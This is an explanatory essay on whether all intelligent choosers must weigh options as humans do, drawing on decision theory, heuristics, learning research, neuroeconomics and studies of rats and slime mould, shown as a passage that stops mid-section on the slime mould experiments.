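# Must Every Intelligent Chooser Evaluate Options as Humans Do?

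## What is being claimed when people say that all intelligence chooses as we do?

Decision-making is the selection of one option from several. A *chooser* can be a person, an animal, an insect colony or a machine. In the most familiar account of decision-making, the chooser lists the options, forecasts what each would lead to, weighs the results and picks the best. *Deliberation*, a slightly broader term, means comparing options at the moment of choice by considering what each would lead to or the reasons for choosing it.

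Some philosophers and computer scientists think something like this account holds for intelligence in general, while others think it is badly wrong about machines. For a long time, humans were the only highly capable choosers anyone could study, so there was little to test the account on. AI systems now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous mathematical conjectures, so researchers can test the account on capable choosers that are not human.

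### The everyday picture and its rival

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) give an unusually explicit version of the everyday picture in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, a paper in the philosophy of physics. To determine whether a purely quantum system could be an agent, they specify that an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to work out what each available action would probably bring about, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility. They intend these conditions to apply to both natural and artificial agents.

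*Expected utility* is the sum, over an option's possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its worth to the chooser. In an example from Adlam and colleagues, a person is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus, and the chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet is worth −10 and exercise +5, so a wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one +5. The expected utility of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, so the person should take the bus if it scores higher than −3. Adlam and colleagues know that hardly anyone does this calculation in practice. They call the formula an idealisation, but hold that it still captures the rough form of many important decisions.

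Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), has looked for a model of decision-making that psychology, economics, neuroscience, control theory and AI could share. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) proposes four components. Perception summarizes the situation. A policy uses that summary to choose an action. A value function quickly estimates how much reward lies ahead, much as intuition does. A transition model predicts what would follow a given action.

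A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions, however a system stores or computes it. A *world model* is information for predicting how the environment will change after each possible action. Sutton calls this a transition model. A system can follow a policy without a world model. Planning, in Sutton's scheme, is the further step of running the model to improve the policy. Sutton concedes that few real agents have all four components fully developed.

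The philosopher Christian List requires even less. In *Can AI systems have free will* (2025), he says that to explain what any agent does, we assume that it had options, evaluated them in light of its goals and chose one on that basis. But he adds in a footnote that the evaluation can be anything from slow and deliberative to fast and instinctive, so a chooser can fit this description without forecasting anything.

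The rival view starts from how engineers build learned systems. A *training objective* is the mathematical quantity that a learning procedure raises or lowers by adjusting a system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. St George's House's *The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (2023) gives examples of the goals people set for such systems: the shortest distance to a destination, the risk that an offender will reoffend, and the antibiotic potential of a molecule. On the rival view, these systems only optimise a quantity of this kind, and nobody should call that deliberation.

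Critics who share this view differ in their objections. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) objects that AI systems have no purposes of their own, because people set them from outside. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in a Moritz College of Law lecture announced as *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, grants that machines act effectively and solve problems, but says they do so "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models mimic people and are "not about figuring out what to do". Patel answered that imitating trillions of words would seem to require a world model, and Sutton disagreed.

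The complaint about outside purposes is the weakest of these, at least as an argument about deliberation, because an employee can deliberate at length about how to meet goals an employer has set. The complaint may also be becoming outdated, since *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that newer "agentic" systems represent and revise their own goals. Floridi's and Sutton's complaints, which are about what goes on inside the machine, bear directly on the question.

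### Three claims

"All intelligence chooses as we do" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

The *description claim* is that an observer can describe a capable chooser's choices as maximising some quantity, whatever happens inside it. Without further restrictions, this claim is too easy to satisfy. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that any system that takes in signals and produces actions step by step has some description in terms of goals and beliefs. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, they can also construct an imaginary environment and goal for which that behaviour is the single best policy. They do this by choosing a goal that the system permanently fails if it ever does anything other than what it in fact does. By that standard, even a broken thermostat maximises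 something. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a description would often help to explain a real agent. The description claim therefore has content only if someone names the quantity beforehand (travel time, say, or food gathered per hour) or restricts the form the description may take, as the axioms of decision theory do.

The *forecasting claim* is that a capable chooser must choose using a model of what its actions lead to. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, calls a system "consequentialist" if it selects actions by their predicted results. (The word here describes a way of thinking, rather than the family of moral theories it usually names.) The entry contrasts such systems with ones that only behave as if they forecast. Natural selection shaped spiders to spin webs that catch prey, but it has no model of flies. A program that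 has learned the video game Pong may be repeating moves that won last time, without predicting what moving the paddle will do.

So the description claim can be true where the forecasting claim is false. The Pong program's moves fit the description "maximises points". A difference shows up only when the environment changes. Arbital gives the example of birth control. Human desires evolved around reproduction in ancestral conditions, and they did not readjust when contraception arrived.

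A system could also have a world model without using it to choose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would contain a world model and answer questions with probabilities, but would pursue no goals in the world. If it could be built, it would forecast and leave the choosing to others. Finding a world model inside a system is therefore not enough to support the forecasting claim, which also requires that the system use the model to choose.

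The *same-process claim* is that a capable chooser must go through the steps that people go through when they weigh options. This is much more specific than the forecasting claim, which requires only that a capable chooser pick options by their forecast results. A chess program that searches deep into the game does this within chess, but it may examine millions of positions before each move, which no human player does. The same-process claim could therefore be false even if every capable chooser forecasts.

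The claims do not form a strict hierarchy in which each includes the one below it. For example, a chooser might forecast very accurately and still prefer the bridge to the tunnel, the tunnel to the ferry, and the ferry to the bridge. No fixed ranking of the three routes would describe its choices.

The claim also depends on how its terms are defined. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines agency as a process and an agent as any system whose inner workings allow it to carry that process out. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) distinguishes resolving a hard choice by deliberation from merely ending up with an option, which a coin toss or a simple reward formula can achieve. Adlam and colleagues include forecasting in their concept of an agent, while allowing that other fields may need other concepts. These uses are all reasonable, but if an agent is by definition something that forecasts,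 then "every agent forecasts" is not a discovery about intelligence. It remains an open question whether everything that chooses *well* is an agent in that sense.

### Why the same choices do not prove the same procedure

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. The top level covers the problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. The middle level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The bottom level covers the physical machinery.

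Marr's example was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. Addition is the right problem because the order of the goods should make no difference to a fair bill, and a returned item should cancel its own price. The procedure might be to add the digits from the right and carry, and the machinery might be gears or transistors. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure on different machinery, and another register could work in binary and print the same bill.

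The description claim belongs to Marr's top level. The forecasting and same-process claims belong to the middle level, where explanations concern how a mechanism encodes information about its environment and how its parts are organised (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015). The forecasting claim specifies only one feature of the procedure, while the same-process claim specifies the whole sequence of steps. None of the three claims concerns the bottom level, so the difference between neurons and silicon does not settle any of them.

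List uses a similar idea to answer the objection that an AI system merely minimises a "loss function", the objective that training lowers. A human body is a biophysical system in which neurons fire, yet people still vote as they do because of their preferences. An accurate account at one level does not rule out an account at another. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from "it is only mathematics" that a system cannot be weighing options, but it gives no reason to think that a particular system is weighing them. For List, that depends on whether describing the system as weighing options explains its behaviour better than a low-level account does.

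Choices alone are weak evidence about procedure, because many procedures give the same answers. Suppose one device adds single digits by counting upwards and another looks up each sum in a stored table. Their answers match, but the counting device takes longer to add 3 + 9 than 3 + 2, and the other does not. A slip in counting gives an answer that is off by one, while a corrupted table entry can be off by any amount and will be wrong every time. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework, which is based only on behaviour, does not account for such patterns of delay and error. Anyone who wants to know the procedure has to examine these patterns, open the device, or change the conditions and see how it responds.

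### A courier with two routes

For example, suppose a courier can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. The bridge takes 10 minutes, or 40 when it is jammed. The chance of a jam is 20%, so the bridge takes (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 40) = 16 minutes on average. The tunnel always takes 18. If each extra minute is equally bad for the courier, the bridge has the higher expected utility.

(That condition matters. If the parcel is worthless after 20 minutes, the tunnel always delivers and the bridge fails one day in five, so the tunnel is the better choice even though it is slower on average.)

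Four different choosers could make the decision. Then the chance of a jam rises to 30%, and the bridge averages (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 40) = 19 minutes.

| Chooser | What settles the choice | Jam chance 20% | Jam chance 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-time calculator | Works out both averages from the current figures | Bridge | Tunnel, once someone enters the new figure |
| Written rule | A card with the instruction "take the bridge" | Bridge | Bridge, unless the card covers a higher chance of jams |
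| Stored table | A list of conditions with a route beside each | Bridge | Bridge, unless the list has a suitable row for 30% |
| Trained policy | A network that a learning procedure adjusted over many past trips to lower average travel time | Bridge | Bridge, unless its inputs reveal the change and its training covered it |

Before the change, the description claim holds for all four, since each takes the route with the lowest average time. Only the calculator clearly forecasts, using a tiny world model in which the bridge takes 10 minutes or 40, each with a given probability. Only the trained policy has a training objective, which is average travel time, but its network doesn't have to calculate a travel time when choosing a route. A human courier who remembers last week's jam and takes the tunnel to be safe is following a fifth procedure, which counts against the same-process claim.

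The change to a 30% chance of a jam only partly separates the choosers. A calculator without information about the extra traffic keeps picking the bridge, and a chooser can switch without forecasting anything. Suppose the card has a better rule, "take the tunnel whenever the chance of a jam is above 25%." The true break-even point is about 26.7%, so this rule is almost always right, and it switches to the tunnel at 30%, as an informed calculator does.

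The card goes wrong when conditions change in a way its author did not think of. Suppose the chance of a jam is back to 20%, but roadworks mean that crossing the bridge in a jam now takes 60 minutes. The bridge then takes (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 60) = 20 minutes on average. Given the new figure, the calculator picks the tunnel, while the card still sends the courier to the bridge.

Someone could add lines to the table for roadworks, ice and parcels with deadlines. Adlam and colleagues argue that this fails in a complex environment, because the table would need an entry for every combination of conditions and goals, and thirty yes-or-no conditions already make more than a billion rows. They conclude that anything that chooses well across so many cases must have a structure that predicts what each action would do, and must run it as it goes along. This is a strong argument against the table, but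 it doesn't show that the predictions have to be made at the moment of choice, since a learning procedure might have compressed those billion rows into a policy that acts without predicting.

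## How do people choose when a choice is complex?

The same-process claim compares other choosers with humans, so it depends on how humans choose. Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about this, and much of their evidence suggests that people have several ways of choosing and switch between them.

### Gambles and the way people see them

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested expected utility by giving people the same choice in different words. In one of their problems, which *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* reproduces, experts expect a disease to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. Another group sees the same options described in terms of deaths. Under program C, 400 people die, and under program D there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3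 chance that all 600 die. This group tends to choose D.

But A and C are the same option described in different words, as are B and D. Someone who attached a fixed utility to each number of survivors would favour either A and C or B and D. In a recent replication of a related problem, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* found that 84% of people avoided risk when the outcomes were gains, while 56% took the gamble when they were losses. The majority choice reversed, although many participants still avoided risk when facing losses.

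Tversky and Kahneman's *prospect theory* explains complex choices with two main changes to expected utility. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. They also treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large probabilities as smaller.

A common formula for the change in probabilities replaces each probability p with a weight, exp(−|ln p|^β). If β is 1, the weight equals p. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, fitted the formula to people searching small mazes and got an average β of 0.7. With that β, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.17 and a 90% chance gets 0.81. The table uses these weights to value four gambles, leaving out the rest of prospect theory.

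| Gamble | Expected value | Value with the altered weights | Attitude to the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of gaining $25 | $2.50 | $4.16 | Seeks it |
| 90% chance of gaining $25 | $22.50 | $20.33 | Avoids it |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$4.16 | Avoids it |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$20.33 | Seeks it |

Many economists think this "fourfold pattern" reflects unusual preferences about risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested that explanation by removing the risk. Participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes with $25 in each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, a participant would get the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, the participant would get the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain.

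Valuing that mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake. Yet the fourfold pattern appeared about as strongly in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and people who showed it most in one tended to show it most in the other. Oprea concludes that the pattern comes mostly from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity: comment* and attributed the result to a confusing experiment. They found that it came from the 75% of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly, and valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Oprea disputes the reanalysis.

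The disagreement is about whether people have odd tastes or make systematic mistakes. Either way, expected utility describes their choices badly, so the description claim fits people poorly if it is limited to expected utility. Prospect theory describes their choices better, but it too is a formula for what people choose and doesn't explain how they decide.

### Choosing for one good reason

A *heuristic* is a simple rule for choosing that ignores some of the available information. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd have argued that heuristics are often a good way to choose, rather than a source of error. *Simple Inference Heuristics versus Complex Decision Machines* (Todd, 1999) describes *take-the-best*, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. The chooser checks one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, stops at the first cue on which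 the two things differ, and decides by that cue alone.

For example, suppose someone has to guess which of two towns has more people, and knows these facts:

| Cue, most reliable first | Town A | Town B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has an airport | Yes | Yes |
| Has a top-division football team | Yes | No |
| Has a university | No | Yes |
| Has an express train stop | No | Yes |

The towns tie on airports, so the chooser moves on to football, picks A and stops. Someone who counted all the cues equally would pick B, which has three cues to A's two. A more careful chooser might weight each cue, but would then need to know how much a football team matters compared with a university, which someone using take-the-best doesn't need to know.

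In tests on 20 sets of real data, from the populations of German cities to the fertility of fish, take-the-best was nearly as accurate as multiple regression, and sometimes more accurate. Multiple regression is a standard statistical method that finds the best weights for all the cues, while take-the-best used only about a third of them on average. On cases outside the training data, take-the-best was clearly more accurate. Todd's explanation is that a method with many weights to set can fit accidents in its training data that do not recur in new cases.

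People can sometimes choose with even less information. Someone who has heard of only one of two universities can guess that the familiar one is more prestigious. This works as long as people hear more about prestigious universities than about others.

These results are good evidence that choosing well does not always require weighing everything. They are weaker evidence about how people choose, because a rule can work without anyone using it, and Todd treats what people do as a separate question. The tests also used only factual questions with right answers. Todd notes that more complex strategies have an advantage when some mistakes are much worse than others, such as when a wrong choice is lethal.

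Similar rules can settle preferences, where there is no right answer to check. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, describes the *priority heuristic*, in which a person compares the options on the most important attribute, chooses on that basis if the difference is big enough, and otherwise goes to the next attribute. Suppose a tenant takes the cheaper of two flats if the rents differ by more than $100 a month, and otherwise takes the larger one. Flat A costs $1,000 and has 40 square metres, B costs $1,080 and has 50, and C costs $1,160 and has 60. The tenant prefers B to A and C to B, because the rents in each pair differ by only $80 and the preferred flat is larger. But the tenant also prefers A to C, because A is $160 cheaper.

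No fixed ranking of the flats fits those preferences. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that the priority heuristic can explain several such circular preferences, and the fourfold pattern, without anyone calculating a value. They also cite experiments in which people chose what information to uncover. People tended to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, rather than finish assessing one option before starting on another. We would expect this from someone using such a rule, but it does not prove that people never add up a total.

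Some people don't compare options at all. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about hard decisions they had made, and found that they mostly acted on the first workable option. An experienced commander would recognise the kind of fire, think of a response, imagine carrying it out and, if nothing seemed likely to go wrong, give the order. The economist Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for taking the first option that is good enough.

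Interviews depend on memory, and a commander may have rejected other options too quickly to remember them. But if Klein was right, the commanders used a model of what an action would lead to, as the forecasting claim requires, but skipped the comparison of options that the everyday picture treats as central to choice.

### Habit and planning

Researchers who study learning divide human choice in another way. In *model-free* control, a chooser keeps a score for each action, raises or lowers it after each result, and tends to repeat actions that have scored well. In *model-based* control, the chooser uses a world model to work out what each action would lead to now.

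Suppose the courier from the last section has a running estimate of 16 minutes for the bridge, and each trip moves the estimate a twentieth of the way towards the latest time. The tunnel takes 18 minutes. Then roadworks begin, and a jam on the bridge now means a 60-minute trip. A courier with a world model can hear about the roadworks, recalculate the bridge's expected time and take the tunnel that morning. A courier with only the running estimate ignores the news and takes the bridge again. If that trip takes 60 minutes, the estimate rises to 16 + (60 − 16)/20 = 18.2 minutes, and the courier switches to the tunnel for the next trip.

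A running score predicts how well an action will turn out but not what will happen, so a purely model-free chooser does not satisfy the forecasting claim.

People use both kinds of control, depending on the situation. Sripada discusses experiments by Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman in which people relied more on model-based control when accurate choices earned more, but only in tasks where using the model improved accuracy. If people had simply thought harder whenever more was at stake, they would have done so in the other tasks too. The result is consistent with people roughly weighing the effort of planning against its benefits.

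### How far ahead people look

People who plan could still do so in many ways. In the study by Kryven and colleagues, participants had to reach the exit of a maze in as few steps as possible. Several rooms were out of sight at the start, and the exit was equally likely to be on any hidden tile, so participants had to decide which room to look into first.

A perfect planner would give each possible move this cost:

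steps to a place with a view of the room + p × (average steps from there to the exit, if it is in the room) + (1 − p) × (cost of the best next move, if it isn't)

Here p is the chance that the exit is in that room. The last term has the same form as the whole formula, so the planner has to evaluate every order in which it could search the rooms. To model a limited horizon, Kryven and colleagues multiplied the last term by a number between 0 and 1, which makes later costs count for less. They compared these planners, and several others, with one-step rules such as going to the nearest room or the biggest one.

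In the first experiment, 116 people searched 40 mazes, most of which had only two rooms. The model with a limited horizon predicted their choices best. The best one-step rule did almost as well, with a log-likelihood (a measure of how well a model predicts choices) only 47 lower. The perfect planner did much worse, with a log-likelihood 764 lower than the limited-horizon model's.

In the second experiment, Kryven and colleagues gave 100 people 23 mazes of four to ten rooms. They designed the mazes so that the first options always looked equally good to anyone thinking only one step ahead. This time the best one-step rule fell 262 points behind a planning model, which is much better evidence that people were planning.

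One maze shows the limited horizon especially well. It had two rooms, both five steps away and both with six hidden tiles. Once a room came into view, the exit could be at most two steps away in the compact room, but up to six in the long one. One-step rules don't favor either room, and neither does a perfect planner, for whom searching the compact room first only postpones the possible long walk. But someone who cared less about later costs would search the compact room first, and 71% of people did so, as did 68% when they met the same maze rotated.

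Decision times fit this account. People whose choices implied a longer planning horizon took longer over their first move and less time over later ones, as if they had worked out part of the route in advance. But Kryven and colleagues decline to name a single best model. In the second experiment, the model that outperformed the one-step rules used altered probabilities and an unlimited planning horizon, and individuals differed considerably.

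Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, studied how planning changes when the world becomes more random. Participants moved down a branching tree of treasure chests, going left or right at each step and collecting points. Each chest was labelled with a number from 1 to 9. Each of the three experiments had 100 participants and added a different kind of randomness. In one, some chests gave a random number of points instead of the number on the label. In another, the values of chests further down kept changing, and in the third, the game sometimes reversed the player's move.

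In all three experiments, people spent less time on their first choice as randomness increased. The fitted trends suggest they spent half to two thirds as long in the most random condition as in the fully predictable one. That makes sense if thinking takes effort, because a careful plan is worth less when chance is likely to spoil it.

In the models that fitted best, people looked just as many steps ahead but became less sensitive to differences in value. A simple formula for noisy choice gives the chance of going left as 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is how much better the left side looks and β is the player's sensitivity. If the left side looks two points better, a player with a sensitivity of 1 goes left 88% of the time, and a player with a sensitivity of 0.25 only 62% of the time.

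The best models also valued routes as though every label were reliable. If a share q of the chests give 5 points on average regardless of their labels, a chest with label L is worth (1 − q)L + 5q on average. With q at one half, a 9 is worth 7 points and a 1 is worth 3. Every difference shrinks by the same proportion, so the best route stays the same. The shortcut saves a lot of effort here without leading to worse choices, but people may not use it in problems where it would. Lei and colleagues expect other strategies, such as dropping whole branches from consideration, in larger problems. Practice matters as well. Kryven and colleagues cite studies in which stronger players of chess and Four-in-a-Row searched further ahead.

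### Does the brain put a value on each option?

People might use all these procedures and still depend on a *common currency*, a single internal scale of value for comparing unlike options, such as an hour's rest and a meal. Researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, often assume that the brain has one. Sripada reviews brain-scan studies that give this assumption some support. In them, activity in the same few regions rose with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and social rewards.

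The most detailed evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, describe three groups of cells there in monkeys choosing between juices. One group's activity varies with the value of an offer, another's with the value of the chosen offer, and the third's with which juice the monkey chose. These groups seem to represent the inputs and outputs of a decision.

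A correlation doesn't prove that the cells have any effect on the choice, so Ballesta and colleagues passed a very weak electric current through the region. Two monkeys saw two offers of juice, one after the other. Current during the first offer made little difference, but current during the second, when the monkeys could first compare the two, made their choices less consistent. The later current did not change how much of one juice they would trade for the other, and they responded as quickly as before. Ballesta and colleagues infer that the current disturbed the comparison of values but not the values themselves. Earlier experiments with stronger currents had shifted the monkeys' preferences, as if the offers had changed in value.

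The evidence from switching the region off is less clear. When researchers in the same group silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of mice, the animals fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice or always licking on one side. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced the middle part of the region in six rats choosing between flavours of food pellet, and the rats' choices did not change. On average, it took 1.65 pellets of the less popular flavour to match one of the other, with or without the silencing. The silencing did disrupt the rats' behaviour in another task, so the method worked. In an earlier experiment, silencing the outer part of the region had not affected choices either.

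Both sets of results could be right. Electrical noise in a circuit can disrupt a choice that the animal could have made without that circuit. Gardner and colleagues think several circuits support this kind of choice in parallel. The species and tasks also differed.

On a rival account, the region represents the animal's current situation and how one situation leads to another, with value as only one part of that. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) reviews evidence for this account. Animals with damage to the region can often learn which objects bring which rewards, but after eating their fill of a favourite food, some keep choosing the object that brings it. On this account, the damage leaves old preferences intact but stops the animal from updating them for its present state. If so, cells that seem to encode value may belong to something closer to a world model.

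### The case against value, and the reply

Hayden and Niv argue that the brain does not represent value and use it for choice "by default", though they accept that it may calculate values when it has to. People don't need to put a precise value on an orange and a car to choose between them, and Hayden and Niv suggest that most real options differ about as clearly in the needs they meet.

Much of their case is that researchers have mistaken other signals for value. In an early study of monkeys, cells responded weakly to a food when the alternative was better and strongly to the same food when the alternative was worse. If the cells encoded value on a common scale, their response to a food shouldn't depend on the alternative. Other studies have found responses that depend less on the alternative, but attention and arousal also rise with value, so cells that responded to these would look much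 the same.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If cells encode value, their response to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice should match their response to a single offer of 0.2 millilitres, even when the combination is new to the animal. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this.

They also cite an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and separately which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. Then they had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the latter. They might do this if they had stored "prefer this one" and "avoid that one", but not if they had stored the value of each option.

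Sripada's reply distinguishes several places where a common currency could operate. It might guide learning but play no part in the choice itself, as in policy-gradient methods in machine learning, which adjust a policy directly. It might also be used to compare strategies instead of options. Suppose a person's planning system gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a habit system only recommends B. The values can't be compared with a recommendation, but the person can still judge which system is worth following, based on how accurate each has been and how much time and effort each takes.

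Sripada concedes that people applying a heuristic do not work out an overall value for each option, but holds that they use value earlier, when they choose the heuristic. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths found that people's choices among strategies fitted a model in which they learn from experience how well each strategy works, minus the effort of using it. The model did better than simpler accounts of the same learning.

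Sripada also distinguishes value as a mechanism from value as a formal description. Suppose people are evenly split between two job candidates, A, who has a better personality, and B, who has a better work ethic. Then a third candidate, S, who is very similar to A, is added. In experiments like this, A loses a large share of the choices while B's share stays about the same. Such shifts violate the consistency rules of standard expected utility theory, and critics take them as evidence against a common currency.

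But a person who adds up value on one scale can still make choices that no fixed set of utilities can describe. Suppose their attention shifts between personality and work ethic, and each candidate gains points whenever the attribute in focus favours them. Attention to work ethic helps only B, while attention to personality helps both A and S, who split the wins between them.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning presupposes some common measure of reward, and Sripada grants that people using heuristics skip the valuation of options. They still disagree about how often the brain holds a value for each option at the moment of choice. Sripada acknowledges that the evidence on this and related points is not decisive. A common measure used only during learning does little to support the same-process claim, because two choosers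 could learn from the same kind of reward and then choose in completely different ways.

### "How else?"

The oldest argument for a common currency, which Sripada calls the "How else?" argument, doesn't rely on brain recordings. People constantly trade off food, money, safety, rest and company. Without a common scale, they would need a separate trade-off for every pair of goods. Ten goods would require 45 trade-offs, but only ten values on a common scale. If one of the goods then got worse, a person without a scale would have to change nine trade-offs instead of one value.

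Nothing in this argument is specific to humans, so it might seem to apply to every chooser. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang, 2026) offers some evidence that it extends to machines. Battista and colleagues trained 20 artificial neural networks to choose between goods that varied in amount and probability. All 20 developed units whose activity followed the value of an offer, the value of the chosen offer, or the choice, much like the cells in monkeys. When they removed the connections among a network's internal units, the network could no longer choose, but information about value remained. The networks had apparently worked out values in one stage and compared them in another.

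However, the way these networks were trained favored this result. Their reward was a single number, so they had a common currency from the beginning, and one of their outputs was trained to predict future reward. The result shows that a scale of value is a natural solution for a network trained this way, but not that a network trained without these features would find the same one.

The argument for a common scale is about efficiency, and it is strongest for a chooser with limited memory that must trade off many unlike goods in changing conditions. A route planner that compares routes only by time has nothing to convert. A tenant with the $100 rule can choose between flats without deciding what a square metre is worth, though their choices will sometimes be circular. So a chooser can use rules or stored preferences instead of a common scale if it can tolerate some inconsistency or faces only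 a narrow range of choices. Even a chooser that did need a common scale would not need the human habits of attention and effort that go with it.

### Which human process?

If people use several processes, the same-process claim needs restating. It cannot mean that every capable chooser must list the options, forecast the results and weigh them up, because capable people often do not. Klein's commanders, for example, did not choose this way even in the work they were expert in.

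If we loosen the claim to count any procedure that people sometimes use, almost every procedure qualifies. The courier's written card is a rule of the kind people use every day, and a running score of past trips resembles a habit. A claim this loose would give us almost no information about how an unfamiliar machine chooses.

People seem to have several procedures for choosing, some quick and some laborious, and to use the laborious ones when the extra accuracy is worth the effort. A researcher could test whether a machine does the same by raising the stakes and seeing whether it computes for longer, but only in tasks where more computation helps. A machine may have less reason to economise than people, who think slowly and cannot easily do one thing while planning another. A chooser with plentiful computing power, or with only one kind of problem to solve, might do well with a single procedure.

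The claim could instead cover only the cases where people do plan. Then it would have to include how they plan, which is by looking only a few steps ahead and often treating uncertain things as certain. Those habits look more like ways of coping with limited time and attention than requirements of good choice. In the game with unreliable chests, a computer could quickly calculate the exact expected value of every route.

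## Do animals and colonies choose well without weighing consequences?

If all intelligence chose by predicting and weighing consequences, rats, ants and single cells would do so too. They have to find food and shelter, and they often choose well. Biologists can also study them in ways that would be impossible with people, such as by separating an ant from its colony or photographing a cell every ten minutes while it chooses.

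### Spoiling the food

*Outcome devaluation* is the standard test of whether an animal acts on the result it expects. An experimenter trains an animal to perform an action for a food, makes the food unappealing in some other setting, and then lets the animal repeat the action without giving it food. If the animal now performs the action less than a control animal, it must have connected the action with the food, and the food with its new value.

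The test depends on withholding the food. If spoiled food followed every press, even a rat with only a running score, like the courier's, would soon press less. When no food comes, the score can't reflect that the food has gone bad.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food for free. They then taught some of the rats to dislike the earned food and the others to dislike the free food. When tested with no food available, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others. A general loss of appetite can't explain this difference, because later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

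Rats can choose by forecasting results, but their forecasts are incomplete. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and then got an injection that made them ill. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. Otherwise they kept working for a drink they would have found disgusting. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without tasting it again.

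Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats immediately performed the second action less often, but they performed the first less often only if they had tasted the sugar water again. An animal can apparently know what an action brings without having updated how much it wants that outcome.

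The amount of training also matters. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes repeated findings that animals and people respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice pressed less for a devalued reward only if their training had been short. But long training doesn't always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just had some.

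Even a rat acting from habit can correct itself. In *Stimulus control of habits*, devaluing the food pellets did not reduce the rats' lever pressing while no food came, but the rats pressed less once the devalued pellets started arriving.

### A choice inside a single cell

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with millions of nuclei and no neurons. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes it as a mass of tiny units that expand and contract in rhythm. Where the cell touches food, the units beat faster and the cell softens, so fluid flows that way. Bright light has the opposite effect. Each unit also pulls its neighbours towards its own rhythm, so a change at one edge affects distant parts. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker, while others wither.

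Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave this cell a *two-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler with two slot machines, who must divide the available plays between learning which machine pays better and using the one that seems better so far. The cell started between two rows of 31 small blocks of jelly, some containing oats. In one version, one row had four blocks with food and the other had eight.

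The cells typically explored about seven blocks on each side and then grew quickly along the better row. When the food was placed randomly, they explored about 11. In every version with unequal rows, the cells reached the end of the better row first more often than chance would explain, even when the rows had the same number of food blocks and differed only in how rich the food was.

Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible rules with the cells' movements. The best fit was this one:

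chance of moving right = (food blocks found on the right + 1) / (food blocks found on both sides + 2)

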